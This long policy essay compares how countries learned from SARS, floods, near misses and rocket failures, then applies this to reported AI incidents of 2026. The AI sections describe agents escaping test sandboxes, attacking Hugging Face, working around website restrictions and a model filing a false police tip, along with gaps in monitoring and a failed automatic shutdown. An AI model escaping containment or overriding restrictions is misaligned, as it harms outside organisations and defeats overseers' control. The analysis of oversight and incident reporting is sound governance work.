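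If this link were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40%. Hong Kong fits the idea that trust in other people matters more, because people there distrusted the government but could expect almost everyone to wear a mask. Trust may also work together with experience, since people who have been through an epidemic know what their neighbours are likely to do. However, Bollyky and colleagues could not explain most of the variation in infections with trust or anything else in their data.

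Preparedness scores mainly record a country's formal capacities, whereas Taiwan and South Korea had practised using theirs, so the scores' failure is not direct evidence against the value of SARS experience. Reported deaths can also mislead. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries counted infections and deaths more fully, which makes their results look worse than those of countries that missed many. If SARS experience improved disease surveillance, studies based on reported deaths would underestimate its benefit.

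Border control mattered in most of the successful places. Chang and colleagues found that countries with more foreign tourists had more cases and deaths, mostly in the first half of 2020. Taiwan, New Zealand and Australia are islands, and South Korea has no open land border, so they could screen or stop nearly everyone who arrived. The United Kingdom is also an island, but it kept its borders largely open in early 2020. In Pablos-Méndez and colleagues' data, island countries had lower death rates on average, though the difference was not statistically significant.

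Age does not explain this difference between countries. Bollyky and colleagues attribute about 47% of the variation in infection fatality rates to the age of the population, which helps to explain low reported death rates in much of Africa. But Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong had median ages in the low to middle forties, close to the Western median of 43, so their populations were old enough to suffer many deaths if the virus had spread widely.

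### Were people already immune?

Another theory is that people in East Asia had some protection before COVID-19 arrived. SARS cannot have provided that protection, because very few people had caught SARS, and Pablos-Méndez and colleagues note that antibodies against it did not last long.

People might instead have been exposed to related coronaviruses without knowing it. Bollyky and colleagues tried to account for this by counting the bat species in each country that can carry such viruses. This is a very indirect measure, since people who live near bats haven't necessarily been infected, and it was not among the factors that explained most variation. Chiu, Scholl and colleagues (2021), in *So Few COVID-19 Cases in Taiwan*, raise another possibility, that the general immune health of Taiwan's population helped. Genetic protection also seems unlikely, because Pablos-Méndez and colleagues report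 that Americans of Asian descent had the same COVID-19 mortality as non-Hispanic white Americans.

Hong Kong's wave of early 2022 is the strongest evidence against prior immunity. A population with substantial natural protection would not have lost so many unvaccinated old people. Hong Kong's low death toll in 2020 must therefore have come mainly from preventing infections.

### How much could SARS explain?

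Even if SARS experience halved a country's deaths, as Pablos-Méndez and colleagues' adjusted estimate suggests, it would explain very little of the 114-fold gap between the Western and Eastern medians. In their data, 12 of 18 Eastern countries had recorded SARS cases, against 10 of 27 Western ones. That difference would make the typical Eastern death rate only about 1.2 times lower than the Western one.

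That calculation is unfair to the places SARS hit hardest, because it treats Spain's single case like Taiwan's 346. Most of these regressions measure how many SARS patients a country had, or whether it had any, but not what its government did afterwards. Case counts rank Canada far above South Korea in SARS experience, which makes them a poor measure of readiness.

The cross-country data support a modest effect on speed, but they can't show whether SARS experience reduced deaths in general. For Taiwan and South Korea, the dated record of laws and procedures in use is better evidence than any of the regressions. A more useful cross-country study would compare what governments changed after earlier epidemics and whether they had maintained and practised those changes by 2020.

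## Floods, near misses and rocket launches: what other hazards show

Hydrologists have made this kind of comparison for floods and droughts, which return to the same places far more often than pandemics do. They found that communities usually cope better with a later disaster of similar size, but rarely with a much larger one. Psychologists and management researchers have studied what people learn from disasters they narrowly avoid, and whether organisations learn more from large failures than from small ones.

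### Paired floods and droughts

Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, compared 45 pairs of events from around the world, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. Both events in a pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart, which is close to the gap between SARS and COVID-19. The researchers attributed the damage to three factors:

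- hazard, the severity of the event itself, such as the amount of rain or the length of a drought;
- exposure, the people and property in the affected area;
- vulnerability, which covers low public awareness, poor preparation, weak emergency management and a limited capacity to cope.

They also scored shortcomings in management, such as problems with levees or poorly organised warnings. Each score ran from −2 for a large decrease between the two events to +2 for a large increase, and a change of more than about half usually counted as large. One researcher proposed the scores based on a detailed report on the two events, and a colleague, a core group and the local experts then reviewed them. The reviews made the scores more consistent, but the people judging whether a city had become less vulnerable knew how much damage it had suffered.

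Vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs and management improved in 71%, so most places had learned something. Whether the damage also fell depended heavily on the size of the later event:

| Hazard of the later event | Pairs | Less damage | Same damage | More damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower or unchanged | 27 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Slightly higher | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Much higher | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

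The top row slightly overstates how much was learned. In ten of the 18 pairs with less damage, the later event was weaker, so damage would probably have fallen even without learning. The other eight are a better test because the hazard had not changed. Vulnerability had fallen in all eight, although in five of them fewer people or less property was also exposed.

Floods in the Piura region of Peru killed 366 people in 1998 and 159 in 2017, although the population had grown. The river's peak flow was about 18% lower in 2017, but that cannot account for the whole difference. Between the two floods, Peru introduced better forecasts and founded two disaster agencies, and charities ran evacuation exercises.

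Kreibich and colleagues call the seven events in the bottom row "unprecedented", meaning that local people had probably never experienced anything similar. In the Swedish city of Malmö, a rainstorm expected about once in 24 years caused €6 million of damage. A few years later, in 2014, a storm expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers and caused €66 million of damage. Cape Town had added a dam and prepared water restrictions after a two-year drought in 2003 and 2004, but its reserves almost ran out in the four-year drought that began in 2015.

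Kreibich and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that levees, sewers and reservoirs work up to a design limit and then largely stop helping. The second is that governments tend to act after a disaster, and people judge future risks by what they have been through. A new levee can even add to the damage by encouraging people to build on the land behind it.

In two pairs of events, the later one was somewhat worse but did less damage. On the Danube in Germany and Austria, the peak flow at one gauge rose from 7,700 cubic metres a second in 2002 to 10,100 in 2013, but damage fell from €4 billion to €2.3 billion. In Barcelona, damage from heavy rain fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018. Both places had reorganised their warning and emergency services, improved cooperation between authorities and invested heavily, spending about €3.6 billion on the Danube and €136 million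 in Barcelona. In each case the investment was larger than the reduction in damage from the later flood alone, so it could pay for itself only over several floods.

The Danube is the stronger example. Barcelona's 2018 storm brought more rain than the earlier one, 45 millimetres against 38, but over 21 hours instead of four. Drains usually fail when rain falls fast, so the 2018 storm may not have been the harder test. In both places, the hazard had increased only slightly between the two events. Kreibich and colleagues think the same measures might help against unprecedented events if governments took them in advance, but none of their 45 pairs of events shows this happening.

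### When luck prevents the disaster

Sometimes the earlier event does no harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure. In one experiment, students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed one or a near miss. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, although only luck had prevented a failure.

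In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants had to decide whether to risk driving a Mars rover in bad weather. Everyone saw data on how likely the wheels were to fail, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

Some reassurance after a near miss is reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a flaw carries either a 5% or a 40% risk of disaster on each mission and considers the two equally likely, so the average risk is 22.5%. One safe mission should lower it to about 18.5%, because a safe mission is more likely if the flaw is minor. But people seem to be reassured more than this. Dillon's *Close encounters* attributes the effect to a weaker sense of danger rather than a lower estimate of how likely the disaster is, so a person can give the correct odds and still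 feel safe enough to ignore them.

Later experiments found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, highlighted research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin in which people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen made riskier choices. Dillon calls this a "resilient" near miss, because people conclude that they can withstand the hazard. When people see a disaster that almost happened, a "vulnerable" near miss, they are more likely to take precautions. After the same hurricane, a family whose house survived might conclude that the house is sturdy, or that a falling tree could easily have hit it.

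Real behaviour does not always match the experiments. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter which found that this false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

Outside the laboratory, Dillon and Tinsley, with Peter Madsen, analysed American airline data from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents, but seemed to learn little from others. This is a serious limitation, because a warning is most valuable before anyone has died from the problem it reveals.

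Near-miss counts are also hard to interpret. During one month at Atlanta's airport, aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in 253,360 interactions. At John F. Kennedy airport in New York, it happened eight times in 148,883. Atlanta's rate was about 50% higher, but no aircraft collided at either airport. The higher rate could mean either that Atlanta was more dangerous or that its controllers were better at handling aircraft close together.

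Managers can influence how staff interpret near misses. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung and colleagues, 2021) found that cancer radiotherapy staff did not handle or report all near misses the same way.

Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That is a good reason to investigate near misses, but the claim relies on investigators searching for warnings after a disaster. Nobody counts the similar events that led to nothing, so near misses can precede most disasters and still be poor predictors of them.

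### Failures in orbit

Rocket launches are useful for studying failure because their results are public and usually clear. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, examined whether launch organisations learn more from successes or failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while success brought little improvement.

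Knowledge from failures also lasted longer. Organisations kept an estimated 89% of it after a year, compared with 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, half of the knowledge from a failure would be lost in about six years, and half of the knowledge from a success in eight months. It is a large leap to apply these rates to epidemics, but if lessons from epidemics faded as slowly as lessons from failures, South Korea would still have had nearly 60% of what it learned from MERS by early 2020. Places that had experienced only SARS would have had about 15% of what they learned. This fits Canada, where precautions decayed, but not Taiwan, which kept using its command centre between epidemics.

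The size of the failure also mattered. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Atlantis* during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and there was little follow-up, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Three months later a similar fault led to foam striking *Columbia*, which broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. NASA suspended shuttle flights only after these deaths, and a major investigation made 29 recommendations.

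Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, cast doubt on the statistics behind such findings. Researchers commonly relate the chance of failure on each attempt to the numbers of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder applied this method to simulated attempts that each had a fixed 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. They still found strong evidence of learning from failure.

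This happens because attempts with the same number of earlier failures form a run of successes that ends with the next failure. The failure in each run therefore always follows the largest number of successes. As a result, accumulated successes appear to raise the risk and each failure appears to lower it again, even though every outcome is random. Ordinary significance tests are also unreliable for running totals like these, and make the false result look convincing.

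Bennett and Snyder then examined American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. When they assigned deaths to patients at random, the usual method still produced an apparent learning effect, about twice as strong as the one from the real deaths. With a method that avoids the problem, they found no sign of learning. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital was, if anything, more likely to die. This test covered only the next ten operations, so it could have missed slower improvements.

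Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that used similar methods, but they do not claim to have refuted it, since its other controls may have reduced the error. Still, Madsen and Desai's main result, learning from failures but hardly from successes, is close to what the method can produce from random data. The 89% and 34% came from the same kind of model, so they deserve no more confidence than the main result. Bennett and Snyder's article has since won a prize, and the judges called the flaw "fundamental" (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026). Madsen and Desai studied rocket launches again in *Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen, 2022), but that study is about timing and is not an independent replication.

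The finding about large failures has wider support, though of uneven quality. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, by Liu and Triantis, cites studies of airlines, mines and rocket launches in which worse failures prompted more learning. Bennett and Snyder also list one of the airline studies. Liu and Triantis themselves present a simulation and no new data. In the simulation, attention to safety rises after a serious error and then declines, and careful organisations learn less from failure because they have fewer errors.

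### The case for small losses

Sitkin (1992) took the opposite view in *Learning Through Failure*, arguing that organizations learn best from small losses. A small loss draws attention to a problem but is not so painful that people spend their energy defending themselves. After a catastrophe, managers may look for someone to blame and staff may hide what they know. A research review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, likewise found that punishment makes people less willing to learn.

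Sitkin thought that only some small losses help organizations learn. Psych Safety, an online guide to this research, lists five conditions for what he called an intelligent failure: someone planned the action carefully, its outcome was truly uncertain, the loss was modest, people responded quickly, and they knew the field well enough to understand what had happened. The *Atlantis* foam strike did not meet these conditions because nobody responded quickly.

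The two views can be reconciled, because Madsen and Desai describe what organisations usually do, while Sitkin describes what they could do if they treated small failures as experiments. Desai also advises organisations to analyse small failures and near misses before a major failure happens. In practice, organisations learn more from large failures mainly because these force an investigation, whereas someone has to choose to investigate a small one.

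### From rivers and rockets to governments

Research in all three fields suggests that people prepare mainly for harm they have suffered, and for roughly the same scale of harm. The flood research is the easiest to apply to governments, because public authorities built most of the defences and ran the warning services. But a government can keep an epidemic small by acting early, which it cannot do with rainfall. Taiwan lost fewer people to COVID-19 in 2020 than it had to SARS, a better outcome than in any of the unprecedented floods or droughts.

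Hong Kong's epidemic resembled a flood much more closely once containment failed. The city's system of isolating every patient broke down within weeks, much as Malmö's sewers did, and the fifth wave killed about 31 times as many people as SARS had.

Applying the near-miss experiments to governments requires more caution, since most participants were individuals making hypothetical decisions. Governments decide in groups, under pressure from journalists and political opponents, and Dillon describes group decisions as a question for future research. The 2009 influenza pandemic still fits the pattern well, since its mildness reassured people in Britain and France.

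The launch study is the hardest to apply because a rocket company may get several chances a year to correct a fault, while a health ministry may face one serious epidemic in a decade, with different ministers each time. Governments can partly make up for this with exercises, which come close to Sitkin's planned small failures. But they learn little from an exercise unless somebody has to act on the results. South Korea's laboratory team acted on the results of its December 2019 exercise, while Britain's health department mostly did not act on those of Exercise Alice.

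## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 have changed so far

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. Both companies have since tightened their own rules, and OpenAI has twice paused the training of its most advanced models. Governments had already begun to require reports of serious AI incidents, under laws they drafted before that summer.

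### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing unreleased models in sandboxes, digital environments usually closed off from the internet. Thousands of agents got out, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents had reached a limited amount of private data and that OpenAI has called the event its most severe of this kind.

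OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two main reasons for slowing down: the attack, and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have "Critical" hacking ability. In an interview that the blog thezvi quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added as a third reason that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as intended.

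Some of this slowdown would probably have happened without the attack. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during the development of any "Critical" model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level for Astra, which obliged it under the framework to slow work on the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra played no part in the attack. The two-week pause is easier to attribute to the Hugging Face attack, because it began in late July, before OpenAI reached its judgement on Astra.

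The attack also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every test in which a model used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning of its more capable models. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A permanent cost like this is easy to cut after a few quiet years, as Canada and France did with their mask stockpiles.

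### Were the lessons in use by September?

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. This was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new safeguards, so it was an early test of them. The table compares the company's promises with the timeline in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

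| Promise | Result on 20 September |
|---|---|
| Keep high-risk work isolated from the internet | Failed |
| Raise an alert within 30 minutes | Met: the alert came within 15 minutes |
| Stop the activity unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Apparently missed: the run continued for two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert |
| Publish straightforward cases within six business days | Met: OpenAI published its report on 25 September |

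An automatic shutdown failed to stop the run, so someone had to stop it by hand. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. That is right about containment, but detection and disclosure had become much faster. By contrast, when an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June, the Australian authorities learned of it only in September.

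The results may not be as good as they look. Transluce, an independent AI research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded when Kahn's article appeared. If the agent did try, the company either missed a second incident that weekend or did not report it as quickly as the first.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would no longer let its most advanced ("frontier") models use the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

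OpenAI published the full rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes them in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). A central control system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The order takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so stopping a model no longer depends on whether each research project has installed its own shutdown. Output also stops if the control system itself breaks down.

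These changes directly address the September failure, much as Taiwan's command law addressed the confusion at Hoping Hospital. However, the 35 seconds start only when the order is given, and in September nobody stopped the run for hours after the alarm. The greater improvement is therefore the rule that a run must pause automatically when monitoring detects contact with the internet, if the pause works this time. OpenAI also continually tests the system by having its strongest models try to break out. The company admits that even several layers of isolation can't guarantee containment.

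### Anthropic's search for its own incidents

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed records of more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes, according to an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). All three had happened during tests with outside partners. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

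Three escapes in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several more escapes, and it cannot rely on the victims to notice them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. The timing suggests that the attack on Hugging Face prompted the review. If so, Anthropic learned from a competitor's incident, whereas Britain's health department had failed to learn from South Korea's MERS outbreak.

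The review covered only cybersecurity tests, and more cases soon emerged. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

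In one of these cases, in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A more convincing false tip could have misled detectives throughout those two months.

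Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This removes the immediate danger but makes the tests less realistic, because many customers will use Claude on the open internet. The company therefore has a good reason to restore access eventually, and it will have learned little from the suspension unless it can then detect a false tip sooner.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it resembles New Zealand's response to COVID-19, which did not depend on experience of SARS. The events of the summer may still have made the delay easier to justify inside the company.

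### Laws that came first

Legislators wrote the main incident-reporting laws in response to forecasts and earlier debates about AI, before any agent had attacked Hugging Face. The table lists the main duties these laws impose.

| Law | Duty | Adopted or signed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2024 | In force; the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August |
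| California's SB 53 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | September 2025 | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report within 72 hours | December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Commission an independent audit every year from 2028 | July 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and it drew on a report by experts he had consulted. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, notes that members of the US Congress had also proposed early versions of incident reporting by 2024. The timing is close only in Illinois, where the governor signed SB 315 in the month of the attack. But the state's legislature normally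 finishes its session at the end of May, so the bill had almost certainly passed by then.

Legislators acted on AI while the risk was still mostly theoretical, which is unusual. Taiwan and South Korea rewrote their epidemic laws only after people had died, and Kreibich and colleagues found the same tendency in governments facing floods. The AI incidents may still lead to new laws. Less than five months have passed since the attack, and Taiwan's first rules for its command centre came the year after SARS.

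The incidents have so far prompted inquiries in the US and Europe. TechSpot reports that the attack on Hugging Face led to a US Senate investigation. In October The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

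These investigations may fail because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the agents' escapes. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but an agent reaching a real website by accident hardly counts as a planned real-world test. Ortega's proposal has a similar gap. It would have given AI companies 24 hours to report an incident, but only for models already released to the public. Most of the known incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were still testing or using internally.

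### Near misses and the duty to report

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the reporting duties in California and the EU mostly begin only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A developer has to report the theft of the files that make up a model only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

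By this standard, the attack on Hugging Face was small. One category in SB 53 requires no confirmed harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls. It might have applied in July, but the law excludes behaviour that a test was meant to elicit and requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore probably have kept most of its known incidents private without breaking SB 53. It disclosed them voluntarily and could stop doing so.

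Health and aviation authorities set a lower threshold for reporting and investigation. WHO's 2005 rules require governments to report even a single case of SARS. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI, under which developers would have to report any loss of control immediately, whether or not anyone had been harmed.

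They also want authorities to group small incidents that share a cause, as EU rules already require for computer failures at financial companies. California's law treats each incident separately. Grouping would matter for OpenAI, which has acknowledged dozens of unauthorised actions by its agents since July, because actions that might look trivial individually would together show a persistent weakness.

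Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international action, two qualified for an alert, and the other three were discarded, which meant only that they needed no international response. The discarded incidents included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a failure to pass on a credible warning. Their exclusion shows how hard it is to write a rule that catches near misses without requiring every incident to be reported.

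OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, cites the Hugging Face attack in calling on governments to require better safety and security across the industry. OpenAI has an interest in "harmonized" rules because they could be lighter than the strictest state laws and would make its competitors pay for precautions it has already taken.

### Staff who saw the incidents

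Government AI institutes could preserve knowledge of these incidents, as Taiwan CDC did for SARS, but the incidents have done little to shape the institutes so far. Politics better explains how they have changed. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023. The British one had about 100 technical staff by 2025. The American one lost its first director in February 2025, and a new administration renamed it that June and gave it more responsibility for promoting American industry.

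Most of the people with direct experience of the 2026 incidents work for the companies. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, but the researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

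Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared. A company needs some control over sensitive information, especially about ways to attack its systems. But the dismissals could do damage even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

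Such a loss would weaken the disclosure procedure that OpenAI had announced only 23 days earlier. Fried and Sabin say that any employee can flag a suspected incident and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosing it. The procedure works only if staff feel safe using it. In Wuhan, police reprimands helped keep doctors silent. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it does not extend that protection to reports made to a private evaluator such as METR.

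OpenAI also lost relevant expertise. Korbak and Balesni had led research on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on this method.

### Have people become more careful?

The public has had little reason to change its habits after the incidents at AI companies. The September pause did not affect ChatGPT, so most users may not have noticed it. During SARS, anyone in Hong Kong could put on a mask, but ordinary people have no equivalent precaution against an agent that escapes from a company's test environment.

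Deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate a real person's face or voice, is closer to people's daily lives. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be colleagues. Later that year the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word for checking a caller's identity. This would be a useful habit and costs no more than a mask, but the FBI's advice doesn't show that families have adopted it. Other people can't see whether a family has a secret word, so the habit is unlikely to spread through social pressure as mask-wearing did in 2003.

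The evidence on chatbots is a little better, though not encouraging. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of a possible mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, in which fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential for "disempowerment", which includes distorting a person's beliefs or decisions. That share grew between late 2024 and late 2025.

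One might expect the share to have fallen if news of chatbot harms were making people more cautious. But it could have grown for other reasons, such as more people asking Claude for personal advice. The data also end before the incidents of 2026. Researchers would need repeated surveys, like those of Cowling and colleagues in Hong Kong, to measure a change in habits.

### How easily could the changes disappear?

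Most of what the companies have learned is in documents they control. In August OpenAI promised to revise its *Preparedness Framework*. Six weeks later OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It presented only "initial guidelines" and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. Under the existing *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can reject its internal safety group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

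The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) has more legal force. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's code. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the state can seek a fine if they do not. OpenAI wrote the document before the Hugging Face attack and keeps practices that go beyond the law in the separate *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI moved the 35-second stop and the ban on live internet access into the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it would at least have to explain publicly any decision to drop them.

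| Carrier | Change since July 2026 | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Investigations under existing laws, but no new reporting duty that clearly resulted from the incidents | Legislatures and regulators |
| Company rules | Wider monitoring, faster shutdown, less internet access and voluntary disclosure | The companies themselves |
| Personnel | More security engineers at Anthropic; three fewer safety researchers at OpenAI | The companies themselves |
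| Public habits | No clear change | Does not apply |

After SARS and MERS, governments imposed new duties on hospitals and agencies. After the AI incidents, the companies involved have written most of the new rules themselves, and they also bear the cost of following them. Self-imposed rules can improve quickly, as OpenAI's did between August and November. But competition gives each company a reason to relax its rules, and at present a company could do so without anyone's permission.

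## Would this readiness help in a larger AI crisis?

The AI incidents of 2026 have probably prepared the companies involved for another escape that they can contain. They have done much less to prepare governments for a crisis that spreads beyond one company. In the epidemics, earlier experience helped most under five conditions, which AI meets unevenly:

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed | AI in December 2026 |
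|---|---|---|---|
| The next event resembles the last | Taiwan, early 2020 | Hong Kong, 2022 | Likely for a contained escape; unknown for a larger loss of control |
| The failure is public and outsiders investigate it | Ontario after SARS | China in early 2003 | Partly: companies control most of the evidence |
| Lessons go into standing powers, staff and budgets | South Korea after MERS | Britain after Exercise Alice | Mostly in companies, little in governments |
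| The interval is short or filled with drills | Taiwan and South Korea | Canada | Short so far, but AI changes quickly |
| Officials can act on early signs | Taiwan, January 2020 | Wuhan, January 2020 | Companies can stop their own models; governments are largely untested |

These conditions come from a few places, so they are closer to a checklist than a tested theory. The evidence is best for standing powers and practice, because officials in Taiwan and South Korea left dated records of using both. It is weakest for independent investigation, because Canada's defences decayed even after Ontario held a thorough public inquiry into SARS.

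### Three crises, three responses

Contact tracing and quarantine worked against COVID-19 because it passed between people in much the same way as SARS. AI crises could have far less in common with one another:

| | Wave of AI fraud | AI-assisted cyberattack | Loss of control over an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who probably notices first | Victims and banks | Security staff at the target | The developer, or someone whose computers the AI has entered |
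| Urgent task | Stop payments and warn the public | Isolate and repair the affected systems | Stop the AI and find any copies |
| Who must act | Banks, telephone companies and police | Network operators and cybersecurity agencies | The developer, cloud companies and perhaps several governments |

Learning to stop deepfake payment fraud teaches a bank little about finding an escaped AI model. The attack on Hugging Face gave responders broader practice because it was both a cyberattack and a loss-of-control incident.

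Some capacities would still be useful in all three crises:

- an organisation that everyone knows is in charge;
- fast reporting to that organisation;
- records that show which AI system acted and who was running it;
- working contacts at AI companies, cloud companies and foreign governments;
- backups that keep hospitals, banks and power companies running while computers are off.

Backups also make drastic action easier. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect its side effects to be manageable.

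*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a small pilot study, supports the emphasis on coordination. It uses a method from defence planning, in which planners ask what a government would need to be able to do across many different crises, rather than predict which crisis is most likely. The scenarios covered loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, but not ordinary fraud. For each scenario, the team judged whether a capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effects and side effects. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried.

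Coordination rarely ended a crisis by itself, however. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only measures that could change the outcome decisively, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed AI system in 32%, the highest share. Taiwan's command centre was likewise useful only because there were quarantine officers and hospitals for it to command.

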